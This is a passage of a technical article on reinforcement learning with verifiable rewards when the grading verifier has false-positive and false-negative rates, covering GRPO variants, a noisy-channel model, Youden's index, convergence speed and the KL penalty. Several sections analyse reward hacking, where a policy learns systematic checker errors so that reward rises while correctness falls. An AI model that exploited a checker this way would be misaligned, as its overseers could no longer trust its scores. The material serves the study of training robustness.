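# Reinforcement learning with verifiers of known false-positive and false-negative rates

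## Training a model on verdicts from a checker that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program, instead of a person, grades the model's answers. The model answers the same question several times, the program accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Developers mostly use it for mathematics and programming, where a program can check results easily. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such programs and their errors. They trace the method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

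A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a set of software tests may pass a program with a bug that the tests never reach. Several research groups now treat these mistakes as random noise with a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, and use the two rates to correct the training signal.

### One training step

Given a prompt $x$, the model (called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters) assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. The training program samples $K$ responses and passes each to the verifier, which returns a verdict $\tilde r$ of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. Some verifiers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Others run the response as code or ask a second language model to judge it.

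The verdict stands in for the true reward $r^*$, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, and which nobody observes during training. The designer has to choose what "correct" means. Most work on mathematics counts a response as correct if its final answer is right, even if the answer was a lucky guess. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wanted valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps would be a false positive.

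Suppose for a moment that the verifier is perfect. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r^*(y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]=\mathbb{E}[\,r^*\,s(y)\,],\qquad s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

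This is the policy gradient. The score function $s(y)$ is a vector pointing in the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. The right-hand side is an average over sampled responses, so the training program can estimate it from a few samples.

With rewards of 0 and 1 this estimate learns nothing directly from failures, since a reward of 0 contributes 0. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from every reward. The subtraction does no harm to the average because the score function averages to zero: the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so the sum of their gradients is 0. Hence

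$$\mathbb{E}[(r^*-b)\,s(y)]=\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]-b\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)],$$

provided that $b$ does not depend on the response it is subtracted for.

Suppose a policy has two possible responses, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. The score is then $1-p$ for the right response and $-p$ for the wrong one, and the expected update is $p(1-p)$ for every baseline $b$. At $p=\tfrac12$ with no baseline, a sample contributes either 0.5 or 0. With $b=\tfrac12$, every sample contributes 0.25, so the variance is zero. Adding a constant to every reward likewise does not change the expected update, even when the verifier makes errors.

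### GRPO, its variant without the division, and the KL penalty

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which has to learn to predict rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the average reward of the group instead. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each response the advantage

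$$A_i=\frac{\tilde r_i-\text{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_K)}{\text{std}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_K)},$$

and multiplies the score function by $A_i$ in place of the raw reward. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, each of the two gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every numerator is 0 and the prompt teaches nothing. GRPO also takes over from PPO a rule called clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a token.

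The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it does not quite meet the condition on the baseline. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-1/K$, where $K$ is the group size. This shrinks the update by an eighth for a group of eight, and by under 2% for the 64 samples per question that Shao and colleagues drew.

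Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard questions. For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and falls towards zero as the group approaches agreement. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out this division and also the division by response length, which had favoured long wrong answers over short wrong ones. DAPO keeps GRPO's normalization but discards groups whose rewards are all the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats the three algorithms as different operations on the same number.

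The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO matters when verdicts can be wrong, because GRPO gives unusually large weight to a wrong acceptance on a question the model cannot yet solve. If all 64 responses to a question are incorrect and the verifier accepts one by mistake, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 7.9, about eight times what an accepted response gets when half the group is accepted. Dr. GRPO gives it 0.98, about twice what it would get when half the group is accepted.

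The last piece is the KL penalty. Many training runs maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 for Shao and colleagues and 0.001 for Cai and colleagues. Liu and colleagues set it to zero. They reason that the penalty exists to keep a policy near the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier removes this worry. That holds only if the rule is equally accurate on everything the policy might come to write.

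The penalty also makes the size of the reward matter. Halving every reward doubles the strength of the penalty relative to the reward, so the policy settles closer to the reference. Without the penalty, halving every reward is much like halving the learning rate.

### Two error rates

A verifier can accept an incorrect response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate $\rho_+$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, given that the response is incorrect. The false-negative rate $\rho_-$ is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is correct. Suppose a verifier marks 1,000 responses, of which 400 are correct:

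| | Accepted ($\tilde r=1$) | Rejected ($\tilde r=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($r^*=1$) | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Incorrect ($r^*=0$) | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Here $\rho_-$ is 80/400, or 20%, and $\rho_+$ is 60/600, or 10%. The denominators are easy to get wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches for verifier faults by feeding verifiers generated answers, explicitly defines the false-negative rate over truly correct completions and the false-positive rate over truly incorrect ones. Published figures often use other denominators. In the table, false negatives make up 8% of all responses and 13% of the rejected ones, and neither number is $\rho_-$.

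The share of rejections that are mistakes also changes as the policy improves. If 800 of its 1,000 responses become correct and both error rates stay the same, the verifier rejects 160 correct responses and 180 incorrect ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes, up from 13%. A finding such as "38% of the rejected answers were in fact correct" therefore depends on the model's accuracy at the time as well as on the verifier.

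In a GRPO group, false positives and false negatives interact because each response's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the verifier accepts one of them and one incorrect response. The two accepted responses each get an advantage of +1.73. The rejected correct response gets −0.58, the same as the five rejected incorrect ones, so the update pushes the model away from it.

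### Which way real verifiers err

Cai and colleagues give examples of a false negative and a false positive, both from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The model answered 0.028672, and an exact-match rule rejected it because the answer key gives the same number as 448/15625. Another problem asks for an alternating sum whose value is −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and then printed a string of empty answer boxes, but a language-model judge accepted the response.

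Their counts over the whole benchmark show the same pattern. The rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives, while the language-model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Gupta and Joshi repeat these results as 10.4% false negatives for the rule, and as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for the judge. Cai and colleagues label these percentages "marginal rates", meaning shares of all 500 items. They are not $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, and using them as such in a formula would give badly wrong results.

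The real rates depend on how many of the 500 responses were correct. In the paper's evaluation, the untrained model solves about 52% of MATH-500. If roughly 260 responses were correct, the rule's false-negative rate was about 20%, and the judge's rates were about 31% for false negatives and 70% for false positives. The judge's two rates add up to 101%, while those of a judge that accepted responses at random, whatever the probability, would be expected to add up to 100%. No possible number of correct responses brings the judge's total below 96%, so its verdicts on these 500 items carried next to no information about correctness. These counts are poor evidence about language-model judges in general, because they come from one untrained model on one benchmark and some of the output was malformed.

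Other measurements in the survey support the view that rule-based checkers lean towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite Huang and colleagues, who found that when such checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, a false-negative rate of 7% to 14%. On general-science questions, that rate rises to between 42% and 65%.

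Much of this error comes from formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. Full stops and line breaks at the end of an answer account for most of the failures. According to the survey, the four verifier configurations in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. These rates apply to artificial rewrites, and a model that never ends an answer with a stray line break would never trigger that error.

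Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of. According to the survey, the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejects. But the extended suite also makes mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited 2,821 cases in which training had rewarded a program that counted as a false positive, and confirmed that the program was wrong in 1,342 of them, or 47.6% (95% interval 36% to 61%). The other cases could come from a faulty extra test, an input that the task never allowed, or a timeout.

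These tendencies have exceptions. Model-based verifiers are usually seen as too lenient, and some accept a response consisting of a single colon. But Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in one calibration and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Tests that a language model wrote for code repair were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference solution. The survey concludes that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

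A theory that works with two error rates has to address three questions. The first is whether the policy that is accepted most often is still the one that is most often right. The second is whether anyone can find out the error rates, since training reveals only the verifier's verdicts, not whether responses are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are in general insufficient even to detect accepted errors. The third question is what happens if errors depend on the response, such as its format or opening words, so that the model can change how often the verifier errs by changing what it writes. Moya and colleagues describe conditions under which reward then rises while correctness falls.

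## Verifier error as a noisy channel, and when the best policy stays the same

In information theory, a noisy channel is a process that may alter a message on its way. In the theory of faulty verifiers, the message is the true reward $r^*$ and the verdict $\tilde r$ is what arrives. Four probabilities describe the channel:

| | Verdict 1 (accepted) | Verdict 0 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 1 (correct) | $1-\rho_-$ | $\rho_-$ |
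| True reward 0 (incorrect) | $\rho_+$ | $1-\rho_+$ |

Each row sums to 1, so the two error rates determine the whole table. Cai and colleagues define their verifier this way, writing $\rho_0$ for $\rho_+$ and $\rho_1$ for $\rho_-$. They require the two rates to sum to less than 1.

The model is older than RLVR. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, used such a table to model errors in the rewards an agent receives, adapting earlier work on classifiers trained with wrong labels. Their version allows any number of reward levels. Their $e_+$ is easy to misread next to the notation used here, because it is the chance that a high reward turns into a low one, which is a false-negative rate.

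They restricted the noise for a reason. Everitt and colleagues had proved that if one assumes nothing about how rewards go wrong, the corruption can mislead every agent. The table avoids that result through two assumptions, which Cai and colleagues state openly:

- **Constant rates.** The probability of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on the prompt or on anything else about the response.
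- **Independent flips.** Among responses of equal correctness, the verifier's errors are unrelated to the random draw by which the policy produced the response.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) writes the independent flips as an explicit random number. For each response, the verifier draws $\xi$ uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the prompt and the response. It accepts an incorrect response if $\xi\le\rho_+$ and a correct one if $\xi\le 1-\rho_-$. Suppose the false-positive rate $\rho_+$ is 0.1 and the false-negative rate $\rho_-$ is 0.2. The verifier then accepts every response when $\xi$ is below 0.1 and rejects every response when $\xi$ is above 0.8. The verdict depends on correctness only when $\xi$ is between 0.1 and 0.8, which happens 70% of the time.

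### A checker that draws no random numbers

Most rule-based checkers and test suites involve no such random draw and always return the same verdict on the same response. Their probability of error on any single response is therefore either 0 or 1, so the constant-rates assumption cannot hold for each individual response unless the checker treats all wrong responses alike and all right ones alike. The false-positive rate is instead an average, the share of the policy's wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

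A checker's false-positive rate depends on the policy as well as the checker. Suppose a prompt has one right response and two wrong ones, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and the checker accepts the right response and $W_1$ but rejects $W_2$. If a policy writes the right response 40% of the time, $W_1$ 6% and $W_2$ 54%, the false-positive rate is 10%. If another policy is also right 40% of the time but writes $W_1$ and $W_2$ 30% each, the rate is 50%.

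The independence assumption then requires the average score function over accepted wrong responses to equal the average over rejected wrong responses, and likewise for right ones. Equivalently, any small parameter change must multiply the total probabilities of accepted and rejected wrong responses by the same factor. A policy that can raise $W_1$ without raising $W_2$ violates this, and ordinary training will push it to do so because $W_1$ earns a reward and $W_2$ does not.

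How badly the condition fails depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues chose which verdicts to flip by hashing the data source, the reference answer and the text of the response. A hash turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The same response always gets the same verdict, but among responses with the same error rate, the wrongly accepted ones share no pattern. Long responses rarely recur word for word, so in training these flips are almost equivalent to random ones.

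By contrast, when a rule rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", its wrong rejections share a feature that the model can learn to avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. They call an error random if, given the correctness of the response, it is independent of the prompt and the response, so its rates stay constant throughout training. They call it systematic if it is a function of the prompt and the response, in which case its rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid it. By this definition, deployed test suites make systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes the errors it measured as persistent and tied to particular tasks.

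### From verdicts to accuracy

Suppose that both assumptions hold. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability $1-\rho_-$ and an incorrect one with probability $\rho_+$. Since the verdict is 0 or 1, these probabilities are also its expected values. The true reward takes only two values, so a straight line passes through both points:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho_+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

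Setting $r^*=0$ gives $\rho_+$, and setting $r^*=1$ gives $1-\rho_-$. When $J$ is positive, it is the probability that the random draw falls in the range where the verdict depends on correctness.

Now average over everything a policy $\pi$ writes in answer to a prompt. Let $a(\pi)$ be its accuracy, the probability that it writes a correct response. Its expected verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]=\rho_+ + J\,a(\pi),$$

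and for two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that face the same channel,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\tilde r]=J\,\big(a(\pi)-a(\pi')\big).$$

The false-positive rate affects the comparison only through $J$. If $J$ is positive, the more accurate policy has the higher expected acceptance rate, so maximizing acceptance also maximizes accuracy. If $J$ is 0, every policy has the same expected acceptance rate. If $J$ is negative, the less accurate policy has the higher rate. The table compares a policy that is right 30% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time, under three channels.

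| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | $J$ | Expected verdict at accuracy 0.3 | Expected verdict at accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Counting confirms the first row. Out of 1,000 responses by the weaker policy, the verifier accepts 240 of the 300 correct ones and 70 of the 700 incorrect ones, for a total of 310. Out of 1,000 by the stronger policy, it accepts 480 of the 600 correct ones and 40 of the 400 incorrect ones, for a total of 520. The policies differ by 0.30 in accuracy but only 0.21 in acceptance rate, 70% of the true gap, and the stronger policy still scores higher.

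The acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy even here. With these two error rates, it equals the accuracy only when the accuracy is one third. It is too high when the accuracy is lower than that and too low when the accuracy is higher. The verifier would still reject a fifth of the responses from a policy that never made a mistake. Comparing the policies by acceptance rate also requires the error rates to be the same for both. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 during training, the weaker policy's acceptance rate would climb from 0.31 to 0.38 with no gain in accuracy.

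*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) identifies $J$ with Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, and it runs from −1 to 1. It is also the determinant of the channel's table, since $(1-\rho_-)(1-\rho_+)-\rho_-\rho_+=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. When $J=0$, the table's two rows are identical and nobody can recover the true reward from the verdicts, even on average. Rad and colleagues let the two rates drift over time, so the sign of $J$ gives the direction of learning only at the time of measurement.

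People often describe a verifier by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, but this can differ widely from $J$. If a policy is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, yet its $J$ is 0. Swapping the two error rates leaves $J$ unchanged but changes the verifier's accuracy unless half of the responses are correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes this about its own experiments with swapped rates. The differences it observed therefore do not establish a general preference for avoiding one kind of error over the other.

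Like the share of rejections that are mistakes, the share of accepted responses that are wrong changes with the policy's accuracy, so it is not a channel rate either. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures this share and the share of rejected responses that are truly wrong. It argues that training should rely more on rejections than on acceptances when a high share of rejected responses are wrong and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is not negligible. It also reports the fraction of truly incorrect responses that the verifier rejects, which equals $1-\rho_+$ and does belong in the table. Under the channel's assumptions, the ranking of policies is correct even if a large share of accepted responses are wrong, provided that $J$ is positive.

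### Rates that differ from prompt to prompt

El Mansouri and colleagues let the two rates depend on the prompt, written $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$, but assume they are the same for every response to that prompt.

Real verifiers behave differently on different prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest. They also cite a measurement of how strongly a rule-based checker's failures cluster by prompt. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means all eight responses fail or pass together. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the prompt's difficulty explains part of this clustering.

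Averaged over prompts, the expected verdict is now

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\rho_+(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)\,a(\pi,x)\big],$$

where $a(\pi,x)$ is the policy's accuracy on prompt $x$. The policy has no influence on the first term. If one policy is the most accurate on every single prompt, and $J(x)$ is positive on every prompt, then it also has the highest expected verdict.

A real model rarely has that option, because one set of parameters answers all prompts, and getting better at one kind of question may reduce accuracy on another. Training then maximizes accuracy weighted by each prompt's $J$. Suppose that two kinds of question are equally common, with $J=0.9$ on algebra and $J=0.3$ on geometry. One policy is right on 50% of the algebra and 90% of the geometry, and another on 80% and 40%. The first has the higher average accuracy, 70% against 60%, but its weighted accuracy is 0.36 and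 the other's is 0.42. Training on the verdicts therefore favours the worse policy, even though $J$ is positive everywhere. If a verifier errs more on hard questions, as the one with 49.0% false rejections did, those questions get too little weight. GRPO changes the weights again when it divides by each group's standard deviation.

A negative $J$ on some prompts is a more serious problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. If the same 40% of questions stay reversed throughout training, $J$ is −1 on those questions and +1 on the others, for an average of 0.2. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart still does best by answering everything correctly, but one that could memorize which questions are reversed would get more reward by answering those incorrectly.

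### What it takes for a verifier to be unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study the general question of when a higher proxy reward can mean a lower true reward. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, and they assume finitely many states and actions. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Training on single answers fits this model if the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action.

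Their definition compares two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$. Write $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ for the value of a policy under each. The pair is **hackable** if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$V_1(\pi)<V_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi)>V_2(\pi'),$$

and **unhackable** otherwise. The definition says nothing about how training moves through the set of policies. It asks only whether any pair exists on which the two rewards disagree.

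If a channel has the same positive $J$ on every prompt, no hackable pair exists. The expected verdict is a constant plus $J$ times the accuracy, which is the expected true reward, so both rank policies in the same order. A channel with $J=0$ is also unhackable, but only because it gives every policy the same expected verdict, so an unhackable verifier is not necessarily useful. If $J$ is negative, any two policies of different accuracy form a hackable pair.

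Two reward functions are equivalent on a set of policies if they put the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial on the set if it gives every policy the same value. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1, states that in any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the current state, meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed margin of the best, which means the theorem still applies when only good policies are considered.

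The theorem implies that the channel's assumptions are close to necessary. For a single prompt with every policy allowed, equivalence with the true reward requires the verifier to accept all wrong responses with the same probability and all right ones with the same higher probability, which is the channel with constant rates and a positive $J$. The checker that accepts $W_1$ and rejects $W_2$ violates this condition. A policy that writes the right response 60% of the time and $W_2$ 40% of the time has an acceptance rate of 0.6, while a less accurate policy that splits evenly between the right response and $W_1$ has an acceptance rate of 1. In general, a deterministic checker that makes even one error on the prompt is hackable, unless it gives every response the same verdict.

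With several prompts, equivalence also requires $J$ to be the same on all of them, though the false-positive rate may differ. The two policies for algebra and geometry form a hackable pair because $J$ differs between prompts.

Skalse and colleagues gave a less restrictive result for finite sets of policies. Their Theorem 2 covers any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions. It states that some non-trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to the original one but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof and added the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy with only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, shows why. Only its accuracy can vary, so any second reward function must rank the policies in the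 same order, in reverse order or all equally.

These results do not mean that training will exploit every imperfect checker. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict, since one badly ranked pair of policies is enough, even if training would never come near those policies. Theorem 1 also does not strictly apply to a neural network, which has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. An imperfect checker can be safe to train on if the network cannot shift probability from the wrong responses the checker rejects to those it accepts. Independent flips impose the same condition on a deterministic checker.

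These theorems define value as expected reward, and the affine identity gives the expected verdict. Neither quantity includes a KL penalty, which weighs more heavily relative to the reward when $0 < J < 1$ because $J$ then shrinks the reward.

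## What uncorrected training does under random errors

If $J$ is positive, the verifier accepts responses from the most accurate policy most often. But training takes many small steps, estimates each one from a few responses, often includes a KL penalty, and stops after a fixed budget. Random errors affect the size of the steps, the policy they lead to and the number of responses needed to reach it.

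### The update keeps its direction but shrinks

With constant error rates and independent flips, the expected verdict on a response $y$ is $\rho_+ + J\,r^*(y)$. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,s(y)]=\rho_+\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]+J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]=J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)],$$

because the score function averages to zero. Subtracting the mean reward leaves this unchanged, so an algorithm that only centres its rewards, like Dr. GRPO, makes an expected update $J$ times the clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5.4. With $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$, the expected step is 70% as long as it would be with a perfect verifier, and it points the same way.

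GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and errors change that too. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy on a prompt and $q=\rho_++Ja$ its acceptance rate. The true reward then has standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and the verdict has $\tilde\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The same theorem gives the factor for GRPO as

$$\alpha=J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

The quantity $\alpha$ is also the correlation between the verdict and the true reward over the policy's responses, since their covariance is $J\sigma^2$. It therefore cannot exceed 1, and it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. With the same two error rates, $\alpha$ is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 0.23 for one it solves 1% of the time, and 0.17 for one it solves 99% of the time.

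The drop at the extremes occurs because verifier errors weaken GRPO's difficulty bias. The errors keep the standard deviation of the rewards from falling towards zero on very hard and very easy prompts. For a prompt with 1% accuracy, it is 0.31 instead of 0.10, so the prompt loses most of the extra weight GRPO would otherwise give it.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues turn this one-step result into a trajectory. In their simplest version, the model answers a single prompt either rightly or wrongly, and $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer. A single parameter, the log-odds of a wrong answer, controls $p$. The equation follows in three steps:

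1. Averaged over verifier errors, a right answer's standardized advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by $J/\tilde\sigma$.
2. The expected change in the log-odds is minus the learning rate $\eta$ times $p(1-p)$ times that gap. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears because a policy that nearly always gives the same kind of answer offers little to compare.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much.

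Multiplying these together, and treating the number of updates $t$ as continuous time, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- **$J>0$.** The share of wrong answers falls towards 0, from any starting point between 0 and 1.
- **$J=0$.** The expected update is zero everywhere, and only the luck of sampling moves the policy.
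- **$J<0$.** The share of wrong answers rises towards 1, and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues call the switch at $J=0$ a phase transition, the physics term for an abrupt change in behaviour when a quantity crosses a critical value. The switch does not occur for a prompt that the model never solves, because $p=1$ makes the right-hand side zero for every $J$ and training has no right answer to reinforce.

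Real models can reach both right and wrong answers in many ways. Rad and colleagues group responses into recurring solution paths and find that the learning speed is also multiplied by the sum of the squared shares of the right paths among right answers, plus the same sum for the wrong paths. This factor is 2 with one path of each kind and 0.2 with ten equally common paths of each kind, so learning is ten times slower with ten. The sign of $J$ still determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When $J$ is positive, the right path that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other right paths, while the wrong answers spread evenly across the wrong paths.

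This model covers expected updates on one prompt at a time and assumes small steps and freely adjustable probabilities. A neural network shares parameters between prompts, so the equation describes a tendency and cannot predict benchmark accuracy.

### "Rate, not fate"

Rad and colleagues summarize the case $J>0$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training down but do not change where it ends. Their conference abstract says that noise "primarily rescales convergence time". The equation supports the claim about the end point, since $p$ goes to 0 for every positive $J$, but the slowdown is not a fixed multiple.

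Near $p=0$, almost every answer is right. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, nearly all verdicts are acceptances, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{Jp}$, and the equation becomes $dp/dt\approx-\eta\sqrt{J}\,p^{3/2}$. Its solution falls as

$$p(t)\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2J\,t^2}.$$

If the verifier does reject some right answers, the standard deviation levels off at $\sigma_0=\sqrt{\rho_-(1-\rho_-)}$ instead. The equation becomes $dp/dt\approx-\eta(J/\sigma_0)\,p^2$, and

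$$p(t)\approx\frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J\,t}.$$

Ten times as many updates then cut the remaining errors by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. Rad and colleagues derive both decay rates. The table, calculated by integrating their equation from $p=0.5$, gives the number of updates GRPO needs as a multiple of what it would need with a perfect verifier. All three verifiers have $J=0.7$.

| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | Until 10% of answers are wrong | Until 1% are wrong | Until 0.1% are wrong |
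|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

With false positives only, the slowdown is mild and steady. With any false negatives, it grows without limit as the target gets stricter, roughly as $\sigma_0/(2J\sqrt p)$, so no fixed amount of extra computing makes up for the errors at every target.

The paper's equation 9 obscures this by giving the ratio of the noisy speed to the clean speed as proportional to $1/J$. Its equation 6, derived above, gives $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, which is the $\alpha$ of El Mansouri and colleagues, so equation 9 inverts $J$. Taken literally, it would mean that a worse verifier speeds up training. The sentence below it, which puts training at $J=0.5$ at about twice as many steps, fits $J$ and not $1/J$. Equation 9 also omits $\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, the factor that changes the tail.

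The slogan holds exactly for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The equation becomes $dp/dt=-\eta J\,p^2(1-p)^2$, so a noisy run moves at $J$ times the speed of a clean one at every accuracy and follows the same path in $1/J$ times as many updates. The clean run also has a $1/t$ tail, so false negatives slow the tail without changing its form.

Under GRPO, whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on the policy's current accuracy. On a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, a verifier with $\rho_+=0$ and $\rho_-=0.7$ moves the policy 2.3 times as fast as one with $\rho_+=0.7$ and $\rho_-=0$, although $J$ is 0.3 for both. The first verifier accepts very few answers, so the standard deviation of its rewards is small, and GRPO, which divides by it, takes larger steps. Near perfect accuracy the order reverses. In experiments by Rad and colleagues,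 false negatives did slightly less harm than false positives at $J=0.3$. They cite the two tails in support, but the tails favour the verifier without false negatives. The better explanation is that their model solved about 13% of the problems at the start, far from where the tails apply.

### The KL penalty changes where training ends

El Mansouri and colleagues state in Corollary 4.3 that noisy training converges to a strictly lower accuracy than clean training. This seems to contradict the finding of Rad and colleagues that noise slows training without changing the accuracy it converges to. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include the KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their main equation.

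Take the objective with mean-centred rewards first. Since the expected verdict is $\rho_++J\,a(\pi)$, the quantity that training maximizes on a prompt is

$$\rho_++J\,a(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\rho_++J\Big[a(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

When $J$ is positive, neither the constant $\rho_+$ nor the multiplier in front of the bracket affects which policy is best. Training on noisy verdicts with penalty $\beta$ therefore has the same best policy as training on true rewards with the larger penalty $\beta/J$.

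The best policy has a simple form. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, with the probabilities still summing to 1, gives

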